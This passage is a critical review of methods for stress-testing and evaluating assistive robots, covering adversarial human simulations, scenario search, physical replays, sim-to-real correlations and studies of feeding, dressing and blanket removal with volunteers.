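In virtual reality, the expert found the robot with the larger area under its frontier easier to break than the other robot. He et al. take this as a sign that RIGID correctly identified the more robust policy. However, with only two robots, the match could easily be luck. The evidence that one robot was better also comes from a single expert's impression, which they describe as anecdotal, rather than from a comparison of how often the robots failed with the novices.

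He and colleagues also calculated scores for four methods of training a robot. The first is standard reinforcement learning with one simulated person. The second, population training, adapts a method by Czempin and Gleave and trains one robot with three simulated people who had learned from different random seeds.

The third method, PALM, comes from *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023). It is designed to help robots assist people who behave unlike anyone in their training. The robot learns to predict a person's actions from the recent history of the interaction, and uses what it has learned about the person to choose its own actions. In the comparison, the PALM robot trained with itches anywhere on either arm, which made the simulated person's movements more varied.

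For the fourth method, Robust GT, He and colleagues drew the standard robot's frontier and hand-picked the most damaging adversaries with a naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8. They then trained the robot further, using these adversaries 15% of the time and the original simulated person the rest of the time.

| Training method | Area under the frontier (lower is more robust) | Success rate with simulated people |
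|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| Population training | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| Robust GT (trained on RIGID's failures) | 0.473 | 100% |

According to the paper's text, the existing robustness methods improve on standard training by this measure, and PALM gains robustness but loses some performance. In the paper's table, however, only population training scores better than standard training, and PALM is worse in both area and success rate.

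The table gives one area for each method, with no margin of error. He and colleagues acknowledge that their frontiers are approximate and partly random, because the search does not always find the best adversary. Results also vary between training runs, since the two robots in virtual reality differed only in their random seed but had different areas. The gaps between standard training and the two existing methods are 0.046 and 0.038, and finding out whether gaps of that size are real would require several robots per method. The 0.157 gap between standard training and Robust GT is more likely to be real.

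Robust GT's good score is still not independent evidence that the robot is safer, because the method trains on failures found by the same kind of search that produces the score. Robust GT may have learned to handle RIGID's adversaries without getting any better at handling a user who slumps in their chair or has a muscle spasm.

A developer should not choose a robot by its robustness score alone. The robot trained with population training has the second-best score, but it fails to scratch the itch in 17% of trials with simulated people who are behaving normally, whereas the standard robot almost never fails. If most real users behave normally too, they would probably prefer the standard robot, despite its worse score.

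A user study with all four robots would test the ranking much better than the existing comparison of two. If people had the least trouble with Robust GT and the most with PALM, that would be fairly good evidence that the area predicts which robots cope better with users. The success rates in the table come from simulated people, so they cannot establish whether the area predicts performance with real users.

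### Danger and failure rates

RIGID's adversaries try to increase the robot's loss, which does not distinguish between an inconvenience and an injury. The loss rises both when the robot strays from the itch and when it hits the person's head. One adversary could therefore cause some of the highest losses on the graph by keeping the robot away from the itch, and another by making it hit the person repeatedly.

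To check that a higher loss also means more danger, He and colleagues showed five novices 30 pairs of trials with similar naturalness but clearly different losses. The novices rated each trial from 0 to 7 on how well the robot achieved its goal and how much danger it caused. The researchers subtracted the goal score from the danger score and found that the difference was higher in trials with a higher loss. But this difference rises whenever the robot fails to scratch the itch, even if it does nothing dangerous. Publishing the danger ratings separately would have made the check more convincing.

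None of these experiments estimates how often a robot will fail with users, and He and colleagues do not give a way to convert the area into a failure rate. The chi-squared bound on failure rates does not provide one, because it requires the simulated person's divergence from real users, and RIGID measures the simulated person's divergence from its adversaries.

He and colleagues showed that the frontier enclosed the behaviour of nine people with two simulated robots, and that the order of the two areas matched one expert's opinion. "Predictive of deployment performance" is too strong a description of these results. RIGID is a promising way to find failures before a robot reaches users, but its score still has to be compared with how robots perform in use.

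### Work since 2023

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of RIGID and no study that uses its score to predict the results of a new group of users. Several later papers address parts of the same problem, though.

One difficulty is preventing an adversary from simply refusing to cooperate. Osa and Harada (2024), in *Robustifying a Policy in Multi-Agent RL with Diverse Cooperative Behaviors*, train a simulated care recipient to help a robot feed it in many different styles. In half of the robot's training trials, the software picks the style with which it predicts the robot will do worst, and in the other half it picks one at random. Because every style is an attempt to cooperate, the robot learns to cope with difficult people but not with people who try to make it fail. In tests with four robot models in Assistive Gym, the method was more robust than ordinary co-optimisation,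 but Osa and Harada did not test it with people.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, require the adversary to be rational rather than natural, meaning that its behaviour must be the best possible response to at least one partner it could have had. In a cooperative cooking game, they attacked an agent that normally scored 240 points when paired with a copy of itself. The adversary reduced the score to 4.6 by moving around the kitchen anticlockwise, which is sensible in itself but clashed with the agent's reliance on everyone moving clockwise.

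In itch scratching, this rule would exclude an adversary that hides its arm, since no robot could scratch an arm it cannot reach. It would allow one that holds its arm out in a position that suits a different robot. The rule needs no reference recordings, so it avoids the question of whether they resemble real users. But a tremor or a spasm is not the best response to any robot, so an adversary limited to rational behaviour could miss some of the movements that matter most for people with motor impairments. Lauffer and colleagues tested their method only in games between artificial agents.

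Faster simulators could make it quicker to check how well a frontier covers people unlike the reference. Hinckeldey and colleagues included seven combinations of disabilities affecting arm mobility among the simulated partners in Assistax. Researchers could draw a robot's frontier using one partner as the reference and see how many of the others fall outside it. A frontier that failed to enclose other simulated partners would be unlikely to enclose real users, but this check would not replace a study with people.

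The recordings of real people that RIGID lacked are also becoming available for some tasks. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (Ban, Nagai and colleagues, 2026) covers robots that help people stand up from a chair or lift and carry them. Erickson, one of the researchers behind RIGID, is a co-author. The team used motion capture to record six participants, collecting twelve demonstrations of 10 to 20 seconds for each task. For standing up, a second person stood in for the robot, holding two sticks as its arms. For lifting, the participants interacted with the real robot as it carried out a scripted movement.

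Ban and colleagues then trained a discriminator on these recordings and rewarded a simulated person for movements that the discriminator could not distinguish from those of the real participants. The discriminator receives data only about the person's body, so a robot's mistake does not directly make the person look unnatural. It also compares each moment with the next, so it has some information about how people move as well as the positions they adopt. The recordings total two to four minutes per task, less than the ten minutes of simulated movement that RIGID used, so collecting a human reference set of this kind need not take much work.

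However, Ban and colleagues used their simulated person to train robots, not to attack them. They designed it to respond to sensible assistance, and it cannot recover when a robot does something unexpected. They discarded such trials when collecting training data and counted them as failures when evaluating the robot. A stress test would need an adversary that reacts realistically to a robot already making a mistake, and recordings of successful assistance contain few examples of such reactions.

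## Simulated failures replayed on physical robots

He and colleagues' virtual reality study used a simulated robot, so errors in the simulator's physics could go unnoticed. A replay avoids this problem by using a physical robot. If the robot makes the same mistake when someone repeats the simulated person's movements, the failure can happen outside the simulator. A replay cannot show how often users would run into the failure, because the researchers choose the person's movements in advance.

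### Filling an archive with failures

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick towards one of two bottles on a table. In this arrangement, called shared autonomy, the robot's software estimates from the joystick movements which bottle the person wants and adds its own motion towards it. The software uses an algorithm called hindsight optimization, which other researchers have used in a feeding robot.

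The researchers wanted to know how noisy the steering can be, and how close together the bottles can stand, before the robot fails. They had little interest in the single worst scenario, in which the user consistently pushes the joystick the wrong way, because it is easy to find and unlikely to happen.

They therefore divided the scenarios into a grid, or archive, of 2,500 cells, with 25 intervals for the distance between the bottles and 100 for the steering noise. The simulated person steers through five evenly spaced points on a straight line to the intended bottle, and the search can shift each point sideways by up to 5 cm. The noise is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. Nine numbers define a scenario: two coordinates for each bottle and the five shifts. The simulator runs each scenario until the robot reaches the intended bottle or 10 seconds have passed, and a longer time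 counts as a worse failure.

The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, starts with 100 random scenarios. It then repeatedly picks a stored scenario at random, changes its nine numbers slightly, and keeps the new scenario if the matching cell is empty or if the robot was slower in it than in the one stored there. Simulating 10,000 scenarios took about 20 minutes on a 64-core computer.

The aim is to maximise the sum

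$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(\theta_i)$$

where $M$ is the number of cells, $\theta_i$ is the scenario in cell $i$, and $f(\theta_i)$ is the time the robot took. Empty cells count as zero. The sum, called the QD-score (for quality diversity), rises when the search fills more cells or finds worse failures for the cells it has filled.

MAP-Elites filled 63% of the cells, the same number of random scenarios filled 48%, and an ordinary optimiser that searched only for the longest times filled 39%. Random scenarios filled fewer cells than MAP-Elites because they cluster around a medium amount of noise. The chance that all five points fall within 1 cm of the straight line is about 3 in 10,000, so random testing hardly ever includes a user who steers almost perfectly, like the one in the most surprising failure.

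### Stuck at the wrong bottle

As expected, the robot sometimes went to the wrong bottle when the steering was very noisy. But it also failed when the simulated user steered almost perfectly, if one bottle stood close behind the other and the user wanted the back one. The robot stopped at the front bottle and stayed there, even though the user kept steering towards the other.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two causes. The algorithm assigns a lower penalty to a bottle once the robot is near it, so when the robot passes close to the front bottle, the software assigns a high probability to that bottle being the one the user wants. The simulated user also steers more and more gently as the arm approaches each point on the path. The robot's motion towards the front bottle then cancels out the user's weak input. When the researchers removed the penalty reduction near the bottles, the robot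 reached the right one.

The team also reproduced some of the scenarios on a physical arm, with a person operating a real joystick. This is good evidence that the failures can happen outside the simulator, and Nikolaidis writes that the team later used the failures to redesign the cost function. A developer can benefit from finding a failure without knowing how common it is.

A real user might still get a different result from the simulated user. Fontaine and Nikolaidis confirmed that pushing the joystick all the way frees the robot, so a user can always reach the right bottle eventually. In their pilot studies, people pushed harder when they wanted to correct the robot's path. The simulated user's push depends only on the distance to the next point on its path, so it stays weak if the robot gets stuck close to that point. The simulator therefore records a complete failure where many users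 would be delayed and somewhat annoyed. For a user with weak hands, though, a robot that can be freed only by a hard push may be unusable.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis used the same search to compare hindsight optimization with policy blending, a simpler method that mixes the user's steering with the robot's own motion. Blending caused collisions when the user steered around one side of an obstacle and the robot's software chose the other, even if the user steered almost perfectly. Hindsight optimization avoided these collisions. However, they cite earlier work in which users preferred blending for simple tasks because it gave them more control, so users can prefer the method with the more dangerous failures.

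### Four failures recreated on a robot arm

Simulating a few seconds of joystick control is quick, but longer tasks can take minutes per scenario. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) sped up the search with a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts how a scenario will turn out. The search looks for scenarios that the network predicts will fail, checks the most promising ones in the simulator, and retrains the network on the results.

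They first applied it to the joystick task. The table shows the QD-scores for one robot policy after 10,000 simulated scenarios with each method.

| Search method | QD-score (higher means more or worse failures found) |
|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 9,647 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 |
| Best search with a surrogate model | 21,400 |

The same robot's total was more than twice as bad under the best search as under random testing. The new search also found failures with widely spaced bottles and nearly perfect users, a region where Fontaine and Nikolaidis had seen the robot perform efficiently. If an area of the archive contains no failures, the search may not have explored it well enough.

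In the second task, a person sticks labels on three packages while a robot arm stamps them, and the two must not work on the same package at once. The task is collaboration rather than physical assistance, but the robot still has to work out what the person is about to do. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four scenarios from their archives with a Kinova arm. A user reproduced the simulated person's movements while a depth camera tracked the user's hand.

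In one scenario, the robot has finished package 3, and the person has finished package 1 and is heading for package 2. The robot still has to stamp packages 1 and 2, and package 2 is closer. For each package the person might be going to, the software picks the nearest unfinished package that would keep the robot out of the way. The robot should go to package 2 if the person is going to package 1 or 3, and to package 1 if the person is going to package 2.

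Suppose the software estimates a 20% chance that the person is reaching for package 1, 45% for package 2 and 35% for package 3. Package 2 is the most likely destination, but there is a 55% chance that the person is going elsewhere, so the robot also sets off for package 2. By the time the person's destination is clear, the arm has to travel back to package 1, which causes a long delay.

In another scenario, the software predicts the person's movements well and never gives a wrong package a probability above 30%. The delay comes from the layout. As the arm moves in a straight line between two parts of the workspace, it comes close to its joint limits or to hitting itself, so it has to stop, plan a new route and move to a different position before it can continue.

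The replay is more convincing for the second of these failures, because the arm will run into its own joint limits whoever is standing beside it, as long as the packages are in the same places. The first failure depends on when the person moves and what they do next. The simulated person does not react to the robot, and the user in the replay was copying a recorded path, so could not react either. Someone free to react might well pause or choose another package if they saw the arm coming towards the same one.

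### Why the researchers did not let users move freely

Bhatt and colleagues considered a study of people interacting freely with the robot, but decided it was beyond the scope of their paper. The algorithms they tested had worked well in earlier experiments, and the failures were rare enough that observing them would take a very large number of participants. They would also have had to protect participants from unexpected robot movements. They claim only that the failures will occur "if users act in a certain way".

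This fairly describes their evidence, but they inferred from the algorithms' good record that the failures were rare. They did not measure how often the failures occur. That frequency cannot be calculated from the archive either, because the archive does not account for how common each situation is.

Four replays are also weak evidence about the rest of the archive. The researchers chose the scenarios as examples rather than at random. Even if four randomly chosen scenarios had all failed on the physical robot as they did in simulation, up to 53% of the archive's failures could still be impossible to reproduce, at 95% confidence. Replaying only failures also cannot reveal failures that the simulator missed. Researchers would need to run some of the simulator's successes on the physical robot too, and count how many fail.

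Some of the failures the search found came from errors in the simulator. The file that describes the arm's links and joints contained small errors, so the simulated robot could not reach some places that the physical robot could. Bhatt and colleagues corrected the file. Searches reward long delays regardless of the cause, so they tend to find such errors. Without a penalty for placing objects outside the workspace, the search also exploited the surrogate model's prediction errors so heavily that no run could finish.

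### Engineers' experience with an inspection robot

*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes six months of automatic scenario search at ANYbotics, which makes four-legged robots that inspect industrial sites. The search tool, Surrealist, moves and resizes obstacles in a simulator to bring the robot as close to them as possible. The obstacles are simple static shapes such as boxes, cylinders and walls, and there are no simulated people.

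In a pilot, the researchers generated 429 tests against one experimental navigation algorithm, which reached its goal in 40.3% of them. A newer algorithm succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had generated the tests to exploit the older algorithm's weaknesses. They therefore generated another 422 tests against the newer algorithm, and its success rate fell only slightly, to 68.3%. In one of the five layouts, the newer algorithm succeeded in 89.8% of the tests generated against it, compared with 69.2% of those generated against the older one, so the search had not found the hardest cases there.

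ANYbotics then used the tool on its own software. The results are confidential, so the published evidence on whether simulated failures match real ones is a survey of eight engineers, only three of whom had used the tool. The engineers gave the tests an average of 4.3 out of 5 for realism and relevance. Half had no concerns about the gap between simulation and reality, and half had marginal ones. One wrote, "I never saw a failure case that we did not yet see with Surrealist".

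Yet when ANYbotics tested its current release in the field, engineers found two new types of failure and asked for simulated tests to reproduce them. The search seems to have missed both. Some engineers also wanted the tests to include sensor noise, moving obstacles and less regular shapes, and one said they would still retest the robot in the real world. The engineers' opinion is useful because they know their robots well, but nobody has published a count of how many simulated failures later occurred on site, or how many failures on site had already appeared in simulation.

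### Predicting how robots perform without people

Researchers have measured the match between simulated and physical results much more thoroughly for robots that only handle objects. They usually test several policies both ways and report two statistics. Let $S_i$ be the success rate of policy $i$ in simulation and $R_i$ its success rate on the physical robot. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i - \bar{S})(R_i - \bar{R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar{S})^2 \, \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}}$$

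where $\bar{S}$ and $\bar{R}$ are the averages. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and is around 0 when the two sets of results have no linear relationship. The line can have any upward slope. If three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality and the simulator predicts 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is half the true value.

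The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} \; |R_i - R_j| \; \mathbb{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

For each of the $N$ policies, one finds the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of them. The MMRV is the average of these differences. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 55% of the time on the real robot. If the simulator swaps the top two, the MMRV is only 0.03, because those policies are almost equally good, whereas swapping the bottom two gives an MMRV of 0.2.

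Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, report some of the best figures so far. They used a world model instead of a physics simulator. A world model is a neural network that generates video predicting the result of a robot's movements. Most recordings of robots show successes, so world models tend to generate successful outcomes even when the movements are wrong. To counter this, Tu and colleagues distorted the movements in successful recordings, for instance by opening the gripper too early, and rewarded the network for physically plausible videos that followed the distorted movements.

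They then compared predictions with real results for six general-purpose robot policies, each in the same 90 sessions. The world model generated a video from the first image and the policy's sequence of movements, and another AI model, GPT-5, judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002, so any policies ranked in the wrong order must have had real success rates within about 1.5 percentage points of each other.

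Six policies is still a small sample. If they were chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.85 to 0.998. A high correlation is also easier to get with policies that differ widely in quality than with several versions of one policy, and developers often need to compare versions.

The world model's task was also easier than that of a simulator that runs the policy itself, because the model was given the robot's movements and only had to predict their effects. If those movements were recorded in the real sessions, they could hint at the outcome. For example, a second attempt to grasp an object would suggest that the first had failed.

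Physics simulators can also predict real performance well, but the results vary. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, report a rank correlation of 0.81 between simulated and real success rates for eight policies on the RoboDojo benchmark. Unless some policies were tied, at least one must have ranked two or more places higher or lower in simulation than on real robots.

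### When the simulator causes the failure

Zhou and colleagues also examined why policies fail in simulation. In one trial, a robot puts a can in a basket and lets go. Within one 4-millisecond simulation step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. The can flies out of the basket and the benchmark records a failure, although the robot has done nothing wrong.

The cause was an error in PhysX, the physics engine that the benchmark uses. PhysX treats very small triangles as having no area, so it miscalculates distances to the basket's thin wall. It calculates that the can and the wall overlap by about 2 cm when they are not touching. Solid objects cannot overlap, so the engine pushes the can out of the wall at very high speed within one simulation step.

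To find such cases, the researchers wrote a program that records every step of a trial and flags objects that move faster than gravity or contact with the robot could move them. The program can also repeat the trial exactly, except that it limits the engine's maximum separation speed around the moment of the error. One policy, LingBot-VA, failed 44 trials on five tasks with thin-walled containers, and 40 of those failures included a false ejection. When those 40 trials were repeated with the limit, 21 succeeded.

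Errors of this kind can also produce successes. Nineteen of the same policy's successful trials included an ejection, and ten of those failed when the researchers repeated them with the limit. In some trials, the can had flown up and landed back in the basket.

After Zhou and colleagues repaired the engine, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials, up from 89, and no objects flew away. The repair also changed how five policies ranked in simulation. A policy called HyVLA came first with the original engine, but with the repaired one, the order of all five matched their order on a physical robot, which is unlikely to be luck. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's success rate hardly changed, so an average over a whole benchmark can look accurate even when the results for some tasks are badly wrong.

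These trials used cans, bowls and bread, but assistive robots spend much of their time in contact with something. How often and how fast overlapping objects are ejected depends on the physics engine. MuJoCo, which separates them more gradually, had few ejections, all slow. Zhou and colleagues also tried Bullet, the engine behind Assistive Gym, which separated a 2 cm overlap at about 1 metre per second with default settings and at 10 metres per second with stronger error correction. An error like this between a robot's tool and a simulated arm could register as a blow to the person, and an adversarial human policy would be rewarded for causing it. Repeating RIGID's worst trials with different contact settings would show whether any of its failures depend on the engine.

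### Leaving the person free to react

The studies with high correlations show that simulators can predict the robot's side of the interaction fairly well when the contact physics is right. None of these studies included a person who could react to the robot, so the simulators' accuracy may not carry over to a robot that feeds or washes someone. A can behaves the same way whichever policy controls the robot, and researchers can put it back in the same place for every trial, but a person remembers the last trial, watches the arm and may lean away from it.

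Scenario search has also explored people's behaviour less thoroughly than the positions of objects. In an additional experiment, Bhatt and colleagues let the search vary the simulated person's speed and how rationally the person moved, and the failures were broadly the same. The researchers suggest this is because they limited both settings to keep the person from becoming unrealistically slow or irrational. The limits were sensible, but some people who use assistive robots do move very slowly.

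A study that lets users steer freely may not have to be as large as Bhatt and colleagues feared. The failure could be rare largely because the layout that causes it is rare, and researchers can set up that layout deliberately. They could put two bottles in line and ask volunteers to fetch the one at the back, steering however they like with a joystick. If 20 people each tried once and none got stuck, that would show with 95% confidence that the failure affects fewer than 14% of such attempts. If five of them got stuck, the failure would be common in that layout, and its overall frequency would depend mainly on how often bottles stand in line on users' tables, which researchers could estimate from photographs. If bottles stood in line in 2% of attempts to pick one up, and a quarter of those attempts went wrong, this layout would cause a failure about once in every 200 attempts.

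## Caregiving policies trained in simulation and tried with people

Many developers of assistive robots train a policy in simulation, measure how often it succeeds with ordinary simulated people, and then try it with volunteers who are free to react. They never run an adversarial search. When researchers publish both results, readers can check whether the success rate in simulation predicts the success rate with volunteers. This comparison also matters for robustness scores, because an adversarial search relies on the same kinds of simulated bodies and physics.

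### Eight policies in virtual reality

The most detailed comparison is the Assistive VR Gym study, in which Erickson and colleagues tested the PR2, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base, and the Jaco, a single arm with a fixed mounting. Each robot had separate policies for feeding, drinking, itch scratching and bed bathing. During training, the simulated person held one pose for the whole trial.

To succeed, the robot had to get at least 75% of the food or water into the person's mouth, make 25 scratching motions near the itch, or wipe at least 30% of the markers off the person's arm. The researchers ran 100 simulated trials of each policy. Eight able-bodied participants then tried each policy once in virtual reality.

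| Task | PR2 in simulation | PR2 with people | Jaco in simulation | Jaco with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 77% | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| Drinking | 59% | 75% | 32% | 0% |
| Itch scratching | 35% | 25% | 48% | 0% |
| Bed bathing | 13% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Average | 46% | 50% | 46% | 16% |

The two robots had the same average in simulation, but with people the PR2 succeeded three times as often. The Jaco sometimes moved its arm behind the wheelchair instead of towards the itch, and the PR2 moved away from the person during bed bathing. The PR2 did better with people than in simulation at feeding and drinking, perhaps because participants could lean towards the spoon or cup. Erickson and colleagues attribute the difference between the robots partly to having optimised the PR2's position but not the Jaco's.

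The eight policies rank in a similar order by success in simulation and success with people, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 (1 would mean identical orderings). However, the simulated and real success rates differ by 23 percentage points on average. Some of this gap is chance, because with only eight people per policy, it would average about 13 points even if every simulated rate were exactly right. But chance cannot explain why the Jaco succeeded in only five of 32 trials when its simulated rates imply about 15 successes.

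The high correlation mostly reflects differences between tasks. Feeding was the easiest task both in simulation and with people, followed by drinking, scratching and bathing. The simulated rates would have been less useful for choosing a robot for a particular task. The PR2 had higher simulated rates than the Jaco for feeding and drinking, and it also did better with people on those tasks. The Jaco had higher simulated rates for scratching and bathing, but it failed with everyone at scratching, and both robots failed with everyone at bathing.

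### The same simulated score, different results with people

In pilot tests with members of their laboratory, Erickson and colleagues traced many of the failures to the simulated bodies' fixed heights and rigid waists. They varied the torso height by 20 cm for each sex and tilted the waist by up to 10 degrees in each direction, then trained eight new policies in the same way. In simulation, the revised policies succeeded about as often as the originals, but with participants, the average success rate rose from 50% to 55% for the PR2 and from 16% to 37% for the Jaco.

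The simulated success rate ranked the eight original policies fairly well but did not show that the revised ones were better. It could rank the original policies because their tasks range from easy to hard, and a task that is hard in simulation tends to be hard with people. An original policy and its revised version share the same task and robot, so they differ mainly in how well they cope with people of different heights who lean. A test on simulated people who all have the same height and sit upright cannot measure that difference. If the researchers instead scored the revised policies on the new, varied bodies, the two versions were tested under different conditions, and equal scores do not mean that the policies are equally good.

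Erickson and colleagues do not report running the original policies on the varied bodies. That would have put both versions through the same test, and would probably have exposed the weakness without human participants.

An adversarial search that moved only the arms of the same upright, fixed-height bodies would have missed the problem too.

The simulated bodies did not have to match the participants closely to be useful. The participants' torsos measured between 51 and 58 cm, while the new simulated ones ranged from 44 to 70 cm. Erickson and colleagues report that real and simulated torso heights no longer differed to a statistically significant degree, but with eight participants this is weak evidence of a match. It seems more important that the simulated range included every participant's torso height.

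Averaged over both robots, the revised policies succeeded with people 46% of the time, the same rate as the original policies in simulation. However, there were large errors on individual tasks. If the revised policies had the same simulated success rates as the originals, those rates would differ from the results with people by an average of about 18 percentage points per task.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Participants had a practice trial before each task, always with a revised policy, so any habits they picked up would have suited the revised policies better than the original ones.

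Some of the published success rates cannot be correct if each of the eight people tried each policy once. Three successes would be 38% and four would be 50%, but the results include 42% for the Jaco at drinking and 45% for both the PR2 at scratching and the Jaco at feeding. The two 45% entries also have the same average reward, so one may be a copying error. The PR2's improvement depends entirely on its 45%. The Jaco's improvement is more secure because its average success rate would still be 26% if it had never succeeded at feeding.

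None of the 32 bed bathing trials succeeded, including the 16 with revised policies. The revised policies earned higher average rewards, so they probably did better, but they never wiped enough of the arm to count as a success. Erickson and colleagues describe the revised policies' performance as reasonable on all four tasks, which is too favorable a description of the bathing results.

### Pulling a sleeve onto an arm

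Participants in virtual reality feel no touch or friction, both of which matter a great deal in dressing. In *One Policy to Dress Them All*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm in simulation to pull a sleeve onto a person's arm, then tested it on 17 people aged 19 to 29. The simulated people had random body shapes, heights between 1.5 and 1.9 metres and a range of arm poses, but held still throughout.

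The researchers found it hard to train a single policy to handle all arm poses. They divided the poses into 27 groups, trained a policy for each group, and then trained one policy to imitate all 27. They compared this combined policy with one that had learned all the poses at once. A physical trial counted as a success if the garment covered a marker 80% of the way up the upper arm.

| Test | Combined policy | Policy trained on all poses at once |
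|---|---|---|
| Simulation: average share of upper arm covered | 68% | 34% |
| Manikin: successful trials | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| People: average share of upper arm covered | 74% | 26% |
| People: successful trials | 66% | 1% |

The table's results with people come from 85 trials of each policy, using the same poses and garments. The simulation ranked the two policies correctly, but with only two to rank, this is weak evidence. Over all 425 trials with people, the combined policy covered an average of 71% of the arm, close to the 68% in simulation. The match may be partly luck, because the simulated figure appears to come from before a final stage of training that prepared the policy for imperfect camera data.

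The average also doesn't show how often the robot failed. It succeeded in only 57% of the 425 trials. For the overall average to be 71%, coverage in the failed trials must have averaged between about a third and 60% of the upper arm, which would leave a person still needing a caregiver's help.

Even the physical test on a manikin overstated how well the robot would work with people. The robot succeeded in all 50 manikin trials, which would normally rule out a failure rate above 6%, but it succeeded less often when people held a similar pose. Wang and colleagues suggest that some participants' arms had shapes or sizes unlike those in training, and that people moved without noticing. Holding still is tiring, and most participants had sore arms after 30 trials of one to two minutes each. A replay with a manikin, or with no person at all, would miss these problems.

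In the most common failures, the policy stopped making progress, for example by moving the gripper up and down repeatedly, or the garment caught on the arm. The simulator contributed to the second problem because its cloth was too stretchy, so the robot could pull the sleeve from high above the arm and still succeed. Real sleeves had more friction and stretched less, so they caught.

Later work tried to deal with these limitations by learning from physical trials. In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) judged that most simulators could not calculate the forces between cloth and a body accurately enough. They kept a policy trained in simulation but added a neural network trained on physical trials to predict the force of each possible movement. The robot rejects movements with a predicted force above a limit.

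Sun and colleagues first tested the idea by treating a second simulator, with different settings, as the real world. The original policy covered 77% of the arm on average and the new system 74%, so a developer who looked only at this measure would slightly prefer the original. But the average amount of excess force fell from 45 to 2.7 in the simulator's units. They also report that in 240 trials with ten people, the new system kept forces low and dressed people better than earlier methods.

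All these studies asked participants to keep their arm still. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, let participants move it, for example as if to scratch an itch. The simulator was unstable when cloth touched a moving person, so the researchers also had to train the initial policy on motionless arms. They expected this policy to transfer poorly, partly because the sleeve hides the arm from the camera and a small change in the elbow's angle can make the garment snag.

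They therefore ran 192 trials with eight people who made various arm movements, and used the camera and force data to train the policy further. In 264 trials with 12 participants, the system covered 85% of the arm's length on average. This is close to the 86% that Wang and colleagues achieved with people who held still, although the garments were different. It is a good result for robot-assisted dressing, but it does not show that success in simulation predicts success with users, because the policy was also trained on data from people.

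### Uncovering a person in bed

A robot that washes or dresses someone in bed first has to move the blanket. In *Bodies Uncovered*, Puthuveetil, Kemp and Erickson (2021) trained policies to uncover one part of the body and leave the rest covered. They measured the result with an F-score, which is 1 if the robot uncovers the whole target and nothing else. The simulated person had one fixed body size, similar to that of the manikin they used for testing.

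The scores on the manikin were close to those in simulation: 0.92 and 0.96 for the upper body, 0.95 and 0.86 for both lower legs, 0.83 and 0.72 for the right lower leg, and 0.38 and 0.35 for the left arm. However, each body part had only three trials, all with the manikin in the same pose, and no people took part.

The agreement also depended on the measure. For the left arm, the average reward was 4 in simulation and −222 on the manikin, despite similar F-scores. Puthuveetil and colleagues attribute the low reward to the robot uncovering most of the upper body. But in their formula, uncovering the wrong parts can subtract at most 100 points, so the robot must also have covered the head or moved the blanket too far in at least some trials. The F-score does not account for covering someone's face, which is much worse than exposing their shoulder.

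*Bodies Uncovered* had already found in simulation that some scores fell noticeably when the person's body or the blanket's position varied. In *Robust Body Exposure (RoBE)*, Puthuveetil, Wald and colleagues (2023) developed a method that adapts to each person. A neural network predicts how the blanket will move, and the robot searches for the pull with the best predicted result. Before the trial, the researchers estimate the person's joint positions with a camera, correct the estimate by hand, and measure the person's body.

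Twelve people took part in 120 trials of the method. In 84 of the trials, they chose how to lie on their backs. The table compares the average F-scores in these 84 trials with those in simulations that varied the body, the pose and the blanket.

| Part to uncover | Simulation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Right arm | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Right lower leg | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Right leg | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Both lower legs | 0.77 | 0.67 |
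| Lower body | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Upper body | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Entire body | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The published overall averages are 0.65 in simulation and 0.68 with people. The simulated average appears to include three parts on the left side that the physical robot could not reach. For the seven parts it could reach, the averages are 0.72 and 0.68, still close. But the errors for individual parts partly cancel out in these averages. The robot did much better with people than in simulation on the right arm, and much worse on the lower body. The rank correlation across the seven parts is only about 0.56. In the virtual reality study, the ranking was better but the errors in the success rates were larger.

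Puthuveetil and colleagues found that many failures happened when the blanket caught on upturned feet or bent knees. The friction sometimes stopped the robot and sometimes pulled the blanket out of the gripper. In the simulator, the robot's hand is a sphere attached directly to the cloth, so it cannot lose its grip. This may be one reason the scores for the lower body were so much lower with people. The physical robot also had a shorter reach than the simulated hand.

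### What made the simulated bodies good enough

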